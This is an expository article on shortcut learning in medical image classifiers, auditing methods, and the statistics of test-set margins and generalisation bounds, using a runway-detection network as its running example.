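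A network's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai data had an AUC of 0.931 on a combined test set from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on Indiana patients. Its AUC was also lower when each hospital was tested separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. The combined AUC can exceed both only if the network ranked pairs of X-rays from different hospitals more accurately than pairs from the same hospital.

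A rule that ignores the image and ranks patients by hospital reaches an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set. The hospitals' overall disease rates are enough to explain this, since they imply that about 91.5% of the pneumonia X-rays came from Mount Sinai and 79.8% of the others from NIH. Given a random pair of X-rays, one with pneumonia and one without, the rule therefore ranks them correctly with probability 0.915 × 0.798 = 0.73. In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same hospital, and each of these ties counts as half, which adds 0.125 and brings the total to about 0.86.

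The network could easily learn this rule, because the hospital can be identified from the image. A separate network identified the source of more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal markers that technicians use to show left and right helped, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source.

To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built new training sets of 20,000 patients. Each had 5% pneumonia overall, divided differently between the two hospitals:

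| Pneumonia rate in training data | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better predictor of pneumonia, the internal score rose and the external score fell. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison because the researchers deliberately changed only the disease rates. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. In two of the study's five main comparisons, the networks did not do significantly worse at the new hospital. Labelling also differed, with Mount Sinai X-rays counted as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

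Shortcuts can also arise in data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could distinguish their X-rays every time. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

### COVID-19 from X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays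 from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia data, where positive and negative images came from the same region, also did badly on the other dataset.

DeGrave and colleagues looked for other explanations for the gap. Simpler models did not transfer any better. The label might also have changed meaning, since a published X-ray is more likely to show signs of disease than one from a patient who merely tested positive. But the gap remained when they counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had noted such signs.

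They then swapped the left–right markers between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive image, which divides them by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four of these swaps raised the negative image's log-odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's log-odds by more.

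Testing at a new hospital does not expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that, even at new hospitals, networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body. If men are more likely to have COVID-19 at both the old and the new hospital, a network that recognises men will score better at both. The researchers concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance.

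Other COVID-19 data have given better results. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) reports an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from the training hospital and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. The AUC is modest, but it barely falls on outside data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut. It reports that sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a popular public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Careful data collection seems to help, though a detector for sharpness would miss other shortcuts, such as a metal marker.

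### Where this stands in 2026

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (November 2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two common types of network on the NIH data and tested them at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. The results of this large test were mixed, but the networks still ranked patients well. For one network, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the findings that the NIH and Stanford data shared, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on those that the NIH and Hanoi data shared. It may have risen in Hanoi because panels of radiologists had labelled the X-rays there, while software had extracted the NIH labels from reports.

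The yes-or-no decisions were much less reliable. With thresholds set on NIH data, the same network found one of 121 cases of fluid in the lungs (oedema) and 30 of 220 enlarged hearts (cardiomegaly) at Stanford, compared with about 40% of each at NIH. It still ranked patients with these conditions above most others, but nearly all their scores fell below the thresholds. The study does not establish whether shortcuts were responsible, but it does show that a team that checks only the AUC at a new site can miss a failure that matters to patients.

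Newer training methods have not clearly removed shortcuts either. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) examined MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They found signs that it uses chest drains to recognise a collapsed lung, but the evidence is weak, partly because of errors in the drain labels.

### How to audit a network for shortcuts

The easiest check is to look at the images. Zech and colleagues discovered only by looking at the images that one hospital department stored its X-rays with inverted colours. Pedersen and colleagues found an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* presents AutoQC, a free tool that suggests which images to review manually.

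To test for dataset bias, an auditor can remove the object from every image, **train a new network on the background only** and check whether it can still predict the label. *Identifying Bias in Deep Neural Networks Using Image Transforms* (Erukude, Joshi and Shamir, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with a collection of face photographs. A network given only a seemingly blank 20 × 20 pixel corner of each picture identified the right person 87.8% of the time, against 3.6% by chance.

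A good score on the masked images means that a shortcut is available, but the network under audit may not use it. The background can also contain legitimate evidence, since approach lights and terminal buildings do suggest a runway. A poor score doesn't rule out shortcuts inside the object, such as a chest drain in an X-ray. Masking can also create a new shortcut. If the team blacks out the runway only in images that have one, the black patch reveals the answer, so the "no runway" images need similar patches.

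An auditor can **train a classifier to predict the data source**, such as the hospital, camera or airport, within the training data, as Name That Dataset did for whole datasets. These classifiers succeed so often that success means little on its own. The auditor also needs to know how well the source predicts the label, which Zech and colleagues measured with a rule based only on the hospital. If every airport supplies the same proportion of "runway" images, recognising the airport does not help the network decide whether an image shows a runway. The test also requires records of the source, so an auditor cannot use it to find a scanner shortcut if nobody recorded which scanner took each X-ray.

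**Swapping or removing the suspect feature** tests the finished network directly, unlike the previous tests. If moving a marker changes the diagnosis, the network uses the marker. However, a pasted patch has unnatural edges, which may also change the diagnosis, so the auditor should compare its effect with that of random patches, as DeGrave and colleagues did.

Image generators can now make more realistic edits. *RoentMod* (2025) presents a model that alters real chest X-rays, and its results suggest that leading networks trained to recognise many diseases may use one disease as a shortcut for another. Image generators can also make unintended changes, so someone has to check that only the intended feature has changed. This kind of test covers only features that somebody already suspects of being shortcuts.

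The auditor scores subgroups separately, comparing performance on images with and without the suspect feature. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a network recognised collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 on X-rays with drains and 0.77 on those without. In their own test of MedCLIP, the AUCs were much closer, at 0.840 and 0.812.

The smaller gap is not very reassuring, because a model generated the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and some were wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images and found a drain in three that were labelled "no drain". Small subgroups are another problem. In another of their comparisons, only four of the patients scanned with one make of scanner had the disease.

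Even with perfect labels, subgroup scores can hide a shortcut. Suppose a network detects drains and nothing else, and 60% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones have a drain. Its overall AUC is

0.60 × 0.95 + ½ × (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.95) = 0.775,

where the second term counts pairs with equal scores as half. Among patients with drains, however, everyone gets the same score, so the AUC is 0.5, and the same is true of patients without drains. The gap between the subgroups is zero even though the network relies entirely on the shortcut. The auditor should therefore also compare each subgroup with the overall score, and check how the network ranks ill patients without drains against healthy patients with them.

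### What heat maps can add

A heat map, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the network's output. It seems to show shortcuts directly, and some developers propose displaying one beside each result so that a doctor can spot mistakes. Chapagai and colleagues tested heat maps on a set of Stanford X-rays that radiologists had also marked. With their better network, the hottest point on the map lay inside the diseased area for 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

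They then tested whether a heat map concentrated on the chest is a sign that the network is right. It was not at NIH, and in Hanoi it was for only one of the two networks. Adding the map's concentration on the chest to an error detector based on the network's own confidence gave a negligible improvement at best at every site, and in Hanoi it made the detector worse for one network. A heat map over the lungs can therefore accompany a wrong diagnosis, and may make that diagnosis more convincing to a doctor.

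Heat maps can mislead an audit in other ways. A warm area over the lungs does not show whether the network responded to disease or to the sharpness of the image there. A shortcut spread over the whole picture, like the traces of resizing, may not stand out anywhere on the map. DeGrave and colleagues used the maps only to find possible shortcuts. The maps highlighted the left–right markers and the position of the shoulders, and the researchers then edited those features to see whether the diagnosis changed.

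## What a held-out test set can promise

An audit can find particular faults, but the runway team also needs to know how often the network is wrong overall. A held-out test set gives an estimate, and under certain assumptions the team can calculate how far off that estimate is likely to be.

### The margin on a test score

Let p be the network's true error rate on new images from the test distribution, and let p̂ be the share of the n test images that it gets wrong. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, limits the chance that the test flatters the network by ε or more:

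P(p − p̂ ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²)

The proof uses the fact that, for any λ > 0, p − p̂ reaches ε exactly when e^(λn(p − p̂)) reaches e^(λnε). The chance that a positive quantity reaches a given level is at most its mean divided by that level. If the images are independent, the mean of e^(λn(p − p̂)) is a product of n factors, one per image. Each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), because an image adds either 0 or 1 to the error count. The chance that p − p̂ reaches ε is therefore at most e^(−λnε + nλ²/8), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²).

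If the probability that the true error exceeds the measured error by more than ε is capped at 5%, then ε = √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of test images. With 10,000 images, ε is 0.0122, so the team can state with 95% confidence that the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. The calculation doesn't use the number of parameters, so the margin is the same for networks of any size. Bounds based on the training data usually do depend on the model's complexity, because training fits the network to those data.

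The result depends on four assumptions: the team finished the network before using the test images, the images are independent, they come from the distribution the team cares about, and their labels are correct. The margin does not account for the shift gap.

### When the test finds no failures

Hoeffding's margin is the same for every error rate, so it is wider than necessary when errors are rare. If the network gets 145 of 10,000 images wrong, Hoeffding's upper limit on the true error is 2.7%, while an exact binomial calculation gives about 1.7%.

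The difference is largest when there are no errors. A network with failure rate p has probability (1 − p)ⁿ of completing n independent trials without a failure. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. If no failures occur in n trials, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 10,000 images the limit is 0.03%, compared with 1.2% from Hoeffding's inequality.

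To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the team needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. If it plans to allow one failure, it needs about 47,000. A network with a true failure rate of 1 in 100,000, ten times better than required, still has a 26% chance of failing the 30,000-trial test.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993) did the same kind of calculation for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If the probability of failure must be 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers with one copy of the system would wait about 1.14 million years for a single failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. These figures are optimistic because they assume a constant failure rate, and because a reliable estimate needs more than one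 failure.

Faster testing helps only to a limited extent. A flight control system processes ten or more inputs a second, and Butler and Finelli point out that checking an answer often takes longer than computing it. Accelerated simulation can help, but only as far as the simulator is realistic.

They also considered reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the falling failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six bugs. The fitted trend reached the required 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. A runway team that retrains after every failure and plots the falling error rate faces the same obstacle. Each retraining also produces a new network, so the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero.

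Road deaths are more common than 10⁻⁹ per mission, but they are still too rare for ordinary test driving. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles driverless cars would need, using US rates for human drivers in 2013:

| What the test must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
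|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if there are no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure in the first row comes from the rule of three, dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million miles to get 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

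Fleets have since grown. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, about 50 million of them in the previous three months. At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take over 50 years.

Larger differences and more common events can be measured with far less driving. In Waymo's data to March 2026, its cars had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected of human drivers over the same distance. Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. But Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result.

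These figures combine many software versions, but the rule of three assumes one unchanged system. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer of MIT warns that the constant changes make it hard to draw definitive conclusions. Splitting the miles by version would solve that problem but leave fewer miles for each one.

Comparisons also need matching units. Waymo notes that in 2022 the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the national crash rate would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

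### Evidence from before the test

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build an autonomous car without many precautions, so the post instead considers how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had.

For example, suppose the runway team's earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and the only alternative is a faulty network with a rate of 1 in 1,000. After 3,000 trials without a failure, Bayes' theorem reduces the probability of the faulty network from 10% to 0.6%. This is a useful gain from a small test, but it depends on the initial 90% and on the assumption that only these two rates are possible. The same test could hardly distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from one in a billion, since a network with either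 rate would probably pass. A claim of 10⁻⁹ therefore has to rest mainly on other evidence, such as the design of the whole aircraft.

### Many images from few airports

Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 20 airports, 500 from each. Images from the same airport share markings, terrain and often weather, so the network's errors on them are correlated. If the error rate is 1.45% and the correlation is 0.1, an error on one image raises the chance of an error on another from the same airport to about 11%.

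For groups of m images with correlation ρ, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) = 10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 196.

The 10,000 images therefore give about as much information as 200 independent ones. The standard error of the 1.45% estimate, a measure of its typical random error, grows from 0.12 to 0.85 points. Filming more at the same airports would barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 20 / 0.1 = 200. With 100 images from each of 100 airports, the effective sample size would be about 917.

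The rule of three has the same weakness. If the network makes no errors at any of the 20 airports and the team treats each airport as one trial, up to about 14% of other airports could still cause errors in a similar test. This calculation assumes that the team chose its airports at random from those where airlines will use the aid, which is unlikely if it chose the nearest ones.

### Leakage from the test set into training

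Leakage occurs when training gives the model information that it will not have in use, which inflates the test score. If the runway team shuffles all its images and sets aside 10% for testing, nearly identical images from the same approach will end up in both the training and test sets. The network can then score well by recognising approaches it has already seen. Keeping all images from each airport on the same side of the split prevents this.

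Other kinds of leakage are harder to notice. A team might use the whole dataset, including the test images, to decide which features to keep. A medical model might be given prescriptions that the doctor wrote after making the diagnosis the model is meant to predict.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found such errors in a total of 294 papers across 17 fields. By 2024, their online list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The list does not show what share of all papers is affected, because it includes only fields where somebody looked for errors and found them. In a closer study of civil war prediction, Kapoor and Narayanan found that the apparent advantage of complex models over much older statistical methods disappeared once they corrected the leakage.

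### Using the same test set repeatedly

Information about the test set can also leak through the developers' choices. Suppose a team tests 1,000 networks, all with a true error of 1.45%, and keeps the one with the lowest test error. If the networks' errors were independent, the chosen network would have a test error of about 1.1% by luck alone.

If the team fixes the list of k networks before testing, it can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them. The margin becomes √(ln(20k) / 2n), which is 2.2 points for 1,000 networks and 10,000 images. The correction is small because k appears inside a logarithm.

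Usually, though, each score influences what the developers try next. Even if they learn only whether each new network beat the last, 1,000 tests have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, and each sequence could lead to a different final network. A margin that covers all of these networks is about 19 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful.

Overfitting in practice has been milder than this worst case. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) examined more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the best model. Competitors could repeatedly check their scores on one part of the test data, while a separate part decided the final ranking. The two scores were usually close, and the researchers found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The exceptions tended to have small test sets or test data that were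 not independent and identically distributed. Results on replicated versions of well-known test sets also suggest little overfitting, although these versions introduce distribution shift as well.

One likely reason is that networks trained for the same task tend to fail on the same images, so a network is less likely to score best by luck. The runway team should still keep a final test set that it uses only once, as Kaggle does, because a small bias that may not matter in a competition does matter when the permitted error rate is very small.

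### Wrong labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets and asked people to check them. They estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in each set were wrong, and at least 6% in the ImageNet validation set, which researchers commonly use for testing.

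If 1% of the runway labels are wrong and the measured error is 1.45%, the real error on those images could be anywhere from 0.45% to 2.45%. More images with labels of the same quality would not narrow this range. The team can recheck every image where the network and the label disagree, but this misses cases where both are wrong in the same way, such as when both include the paved shoulder, so the team also needs to recheck a random sample of agreements. If 300 rechecked agreements contain no mistakes, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1% of all agreements are wrong.

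### Rare and severe errors inside an average

A low overall error can hide a high error in rare conditions, as in the day and night example. Measuring the error in those conditions separately requires enough images of them. If only 100 of the 10,000 test images show wet runways at night and the network gets 30 of them wrong, Hoeffding's margin on that 30% error is 12 percentage points.

An average also counts an outline that is slightly too wide the same as one drawn around a taxiway. Even if none of the 10,000 outlines is drawn around a taxiway, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 3 such errors per 10,000 images.

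Waymo's cars have behaved dangerously in ways that its crash statistics do not include. According to Sataua, California barred its driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three of them entered a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. Its published comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, and entering a closed lane without hitting anything does not count as a crash, so collecting the same statistics over more miles would not have revealed the problem. The runway team therefore has to decide before testing which errors count as dangerous, such as any outline on a taxiway, and report them separately from the overall error rate.

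## What the theory of generalisation adds, and where it stops for deep networks

The team can put a margin on a test score only if it keeps the test images out of training. Learning theory can instead bound the generalisation gap using the training data themselves. The aviation regulator EASA asks applicants for "quantifiable generalisation bounds" in Objective LM-04 of its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. For large networks the classical bounds are far too loose to use, and researchers disagree about how much the newer ones explain.

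### From one network to a whole family

Hoeffding's inequality fails on the training images, because training picks out a network that does well on exactly those images. The simplest remedy is the correction used earlier for a fixed list of candidates, which is called the union bound. If training can produce only k different networks, then with probability at least 1 − δ all of them satisfy

generalisation gap ≤ √((ln k + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

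where δ is the permitted chance of error and n is now the number of training images.

For a deep network with a million parameters stored in 32 bits each, k is 2^32,000,000, the number of possible combinations of parameter values. With 100,000 images and δ = 5%, the bound on the gap is about 1,050 percentage points. No gap can exceed 100 points, so the bound is vacuous.

Many of those networks give identical answers on the training images, and counting them separately is wasteful. In 1971 Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a way to count distinct patterns of answers instead. The VC dimension of a family of models, d_vc, is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way, using two labels. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because lines can separate three points (not in a row) in all eight ways, but cannot separate any four points in all sixteen.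 Once n exceeds d_vc, the number of patterns grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ. EASA prints this version of the resulting bound:

generalisation gap < √((d_vc × ln(2n/d_vc) + ln(1/δ)) / n)

With a VC dimension of 10,000, a training set of 100,000 images and δ = 5%, EASA's formula allows a gap of up to about 55 percentage points. A common textbook version has an extra constant and gives 63. The runway team would need about 1.2 billion images to bring EASA's figure down to one point.

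A VC dimension of 10,000 is low for a deep network, since VC dimension usually grows at least as fast as the number of parameters. If it is larger than the number of training images, n, the network can fit any labels on some set of n images, and a bound based on VC dimension alone cannot be useful.

### Fitting coin tosses, and fitting with room to spare

The VC dimension depends on the worst possible set of images. Rademacher complexity uses the images the team actually has. Toss a coin for each image xᵢ to give it a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, then find the model f in the family that matches these labels best:

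Rad = average over coin tosses of the maximum over f of (1/n) × [σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)]

Here f(xᵢ) is the model's answer, also +1 or −1. A family that can fit any coin tosses has Rad = 1, and a family that can hardly fit noise has a value near 0. With probability at least 1 − δ,

generalisation gap ≤ Rad + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

The last term is only 1.3 points for 100,000 images, so almost everything depends on Rad.

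Another approach takes account of how clearly the network prefers the right answer. The margin is the amount by which the score of the correct class exceeds the best score of any other class. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, give a standard bound of this type, up to a constant factor in the last term:

error ≤ margin error + √((B² d² h ln(dh) × Φ + ln(dn/δ)) / (γ² n))

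The margin error is the share of training images on which the correct class is not ahead by more than γ. B is the largest permitted size of an input, d is the number of layers and h is the width of the widest layer. Φ measures the size of the weights:

Φ = (s₁² × … × s_d²) × (F₁²/s₁² + … + F_d²/s_d²),

where s is the most that a layer can stretch its input (its spectral norm) and F² is the sum of its squared weights.

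The product is the weak point. If each of 20 layers can double the size of its input, the product contributes a factor of 2²⁰, about a million, even after taking the square root. Yi and colleagues obtain tighter versions by using the network's structure and the fact that it is more sensitive to some weights than to others. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) measures how far the weights have moved from their starting values instead of how large they are, but its bounds are for shallow networks. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) say that norm-based bounds for deep networks are still generally vacuous. Some norm-based measures, they add, even correlate negatively with generalisation, so the network with the better value can have the larger generalisation gap.

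### How deep networks broke the old account

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of ten kinds of object, with random ones and trained standard image networks on the result. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, but their accuracy on new images was no better than chance, so their generalisation gap was about 90 percentage points. The same kind of network generalised well when trained with the real labels.

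Rademacher complexity depends on the images and the family of models but not on the real labels, so it has the same value in both experiments. Any bound based on it has to allow for the 90-point gap, even when the real gap is small. The classical advice to choose a family too small to fit noise would have ruled out the networks that worked best.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) discusses the puzzle of double descent. As developers add parameters, the error on new data first falls, then rises as the model begins to overfit, and then falls again. The error peaks near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit every training example.

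A linear model with noisy features shows how this can happen. With 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, typically only one set of weights fits the data perfectly, and those weights may have to be very large to match the noise. With 10,000 features, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. A training method that is biased towards small weights will then produce a model that bases its predictions on many features, so much of their noise averages out.

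Wilson tracks this with the effective dimension,

N_eff = sum over directions of λ / (λ + α),

where λ measures how sharply the training loss curves upwards as the parameters move in a given direction, and α is a fixed constant. A direction with λ far above α counts as nearly one parameter, and a flat direction counts as nearly zero. In both a linear model and an 18-layer image network, the effective dimension rose up to the point of perfect fit and then fell, along with the error on new data.

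The other puzzle is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise in its training labels perfectly but still does well on new data, whereas overfitting in the usual sense makes a model worse. Wilson reproduces the effect with a polynomial of degree 150, using a penalty on each coefficient that is steeper for higher powers. The polynomial fits simple data with a smooth curve, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. However, overfitting was not entirely benign in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with some labels altered, where accuracy on new images declined steadily as the share of wrong labels increased.

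EASA asks applicants to choose a family of models complex enough to fit the task but not so complex that the trained model varies greatly with the training sample. This is still sensible, but the results above show that parameter count is a poor measure of complexity and that zero training error is not by itself a sign that a model is too complex. EASA suggests estimating the variation by retraining on different samples, which avoids relying on either measure.

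### The case against uniform convergence

The bounds described so far rely on uniform convergence, meaning they limit the gap for every model in a family at once. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter argued that this approach can fail even when the family is shrunk to the models that training actually produces from realistic data, which is a natural response to Zhang's experiment.

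A small version of their example shows why. Suppose each input has two parts. The signal points one way for "runway" and the opposite way for "no runway". The noise is a random vector with 100,000 components that has nothing to do with the label. Training on 1,000 examples produces a linear classifier by adding up all the inputs, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. With suitable lengths for the two parts, the scores in favour of the correct answer are as follows:

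| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 1 | about +2, because its own noise is in the sum | about 3 |
| New example | 1 | 0, give or take 0.2 | about 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 1 | about −2 | about −1 |

The classifier gets a new example wrong only if the noise is five standard deviations from its average, which happens about once in 3.5 million cases, so it generalises almost perfectly. But it gets practically all 1,000 examples wrong in the dataset with reversed noise.

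The reversed dataset is exactly as probable as the original. A uniform convergence bound has to hold for nearly every dataset that might have been drawn, paired with every classifier that training might have produced from any of those datasets. It therefore has to cover this classifier on the reversed data, where the gap between true error and measured error is almost 100 points. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that in such a setting the bound stays near 100% even though the actual gap is negligible. They proved the same for one way of turning PAC-Bayes bounds (described below) into bounds on a single fixed classifier.

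There are several ways around this argument. It concerns a constructed example, and real networks may behave differently, although the researchers also reported a similar effect in a small neural network. The classifier in the example looks worse on the reversed data than it is, whereas a safety claim only needs a bound on how much better a classifier can look than it is. The example does not rule out such a one-sided bound. One can also delete the classifier's noise weights, prove a bound for the simple classifier that remains, and show that the two classifiers agree on almost every new input. A held-out test set would give an accurate estimate of the classifier's error without any of these bounds.

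### Bounds that favour simple models

The union bound divides δ equally among all models, but an unequal division is just as valid. We can give each model h a share P(h), provided that we fix the shares before seeing the data and that they add up to no more than 1. The bound then becomes

generalisation gap ≤ √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

A model with a large share gets a tight bound, however many other models the family contains. The usual choice is to give larger shares to models with shorter descriptions. If a computer can store the model in C bits under a code fixed in advance, Wilson uses the limit

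ln(1/P(h)) ≤ C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

The team trains a network, compresses it, measures the compressed version's error on the training data and puts the file size into the formula. With 100,000 images, the margin is about 17 percentage points for a file of 1,000 bytes and more than 500 for a file of one megabyte. The result applies only to the compressed network, so it does not cover the original if that is the one installed in the aircraft.

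PAC-Bayes bounds develop the same idea for a network whose weights are slightly random. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". Before training, the team chooses a probability distribution P over networks, called the prior. After training, it chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, usually centred on the trained weights. Bazinet and colleagues give this version, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all choices of Q at once:

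average gap over Q ≤ √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare datasets, and here it measures how far Q is from P. If both distributions are bell curves with the same standard deviation σ in every direction, P centred on the starting weights w₀ and Q on the trained weights w, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖w − w₀‖² / 2σ².

Suppose training moves the weights a distance of 10. With σ = 0.1, the divergence is 5,000 and the margin is about 16 points. If the network still works with σ = 0.2, the divergence falls to 1,250 and the margin to 8 points. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights therefore have tighter bounds.

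Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025) point out in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* that networks giving identical answers can have very different divergences. In many networks, doubling all the weights into a neuron and halving all the weights out of it changes the distance ‖w − w₀‖ but none of the answers. By searching for the best rescaling, the researchers typically cut the divergence by three quarters and the bound by half, which made some vacuous bounds non-vacuous.

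The following figures use 100,000 images and δ = 5%:

| Method | Example | Margin | What a one-point margin needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (EASA's formula) | Dimension 10,000 | 55 points | Impossible with 100,000 images, even at dimension 1 |
| Compression | File of 1,000 bytes | 17 points | A file of about 16 bits |
| PAC-Bayes | Divergence of 1,250 | 8 points | A divergence of about 10 |
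| Held-out test (Hoeffding) | Any network | 0.4 points | About 15,000 test images |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the methods in the first three rows, because they leave all the images available for training. But a team that can afford 100,000 labelled images can usually set aside 15,000 of them.

Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks on images of handwritten digits. With random labels, the bounds became vacuous, as they should. In 2022, Lotfi and colleagues used compression to prove that a network with millions of parameters had an error rate of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

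Researchers have since extended compression bounds to language models, where neighbouring words are not independent and the loss has no upper limit. Finzi and colleagues (2025) studied models whose training text grows in proportion to their number of parameters, and found that the bound on the generalisation gap shrinks as the models get larger. The resulting bound on loss concerns the average loss when predicting the next piece of text from the same source as the training text, so a low value does not show that the model's answers are true or safe.

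### How much do the newer bounds explain?

Wilson argues that none of the puzzles requires a new theory. On this view, a good learner can represent almost any function but is biased towards simple ones, and generalisation bounds that are tighter for simpler functions have existed for decades. Large networks fit this description because, once trained, they can often be compressed into less memory than smaller networks. Wilson also shows that polynomials and other older models behave in the same surprising ways.

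The account depends on trained networks being compressible, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks are more strongly biased towards simplicity. The theory connects simplicity to generalisation, but we still lack an explanation of why ordinary training finds simple solutions.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* They prove that, for most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how the prior distributes probability across networks with high and low training error. For one common bound to guarantee an error of 1.5% from 60,000 examples, the prior must assign a probability above 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to networks with training error below 1.65%.

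This condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose that every network under a prior already sorted images of handwritten digits into 20 groups, each containing only one digit, and that only the label for each group was left to chance. The prior would still put a probability of only about 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ on networks that good. Much of the work is therefore in choosing the prior.

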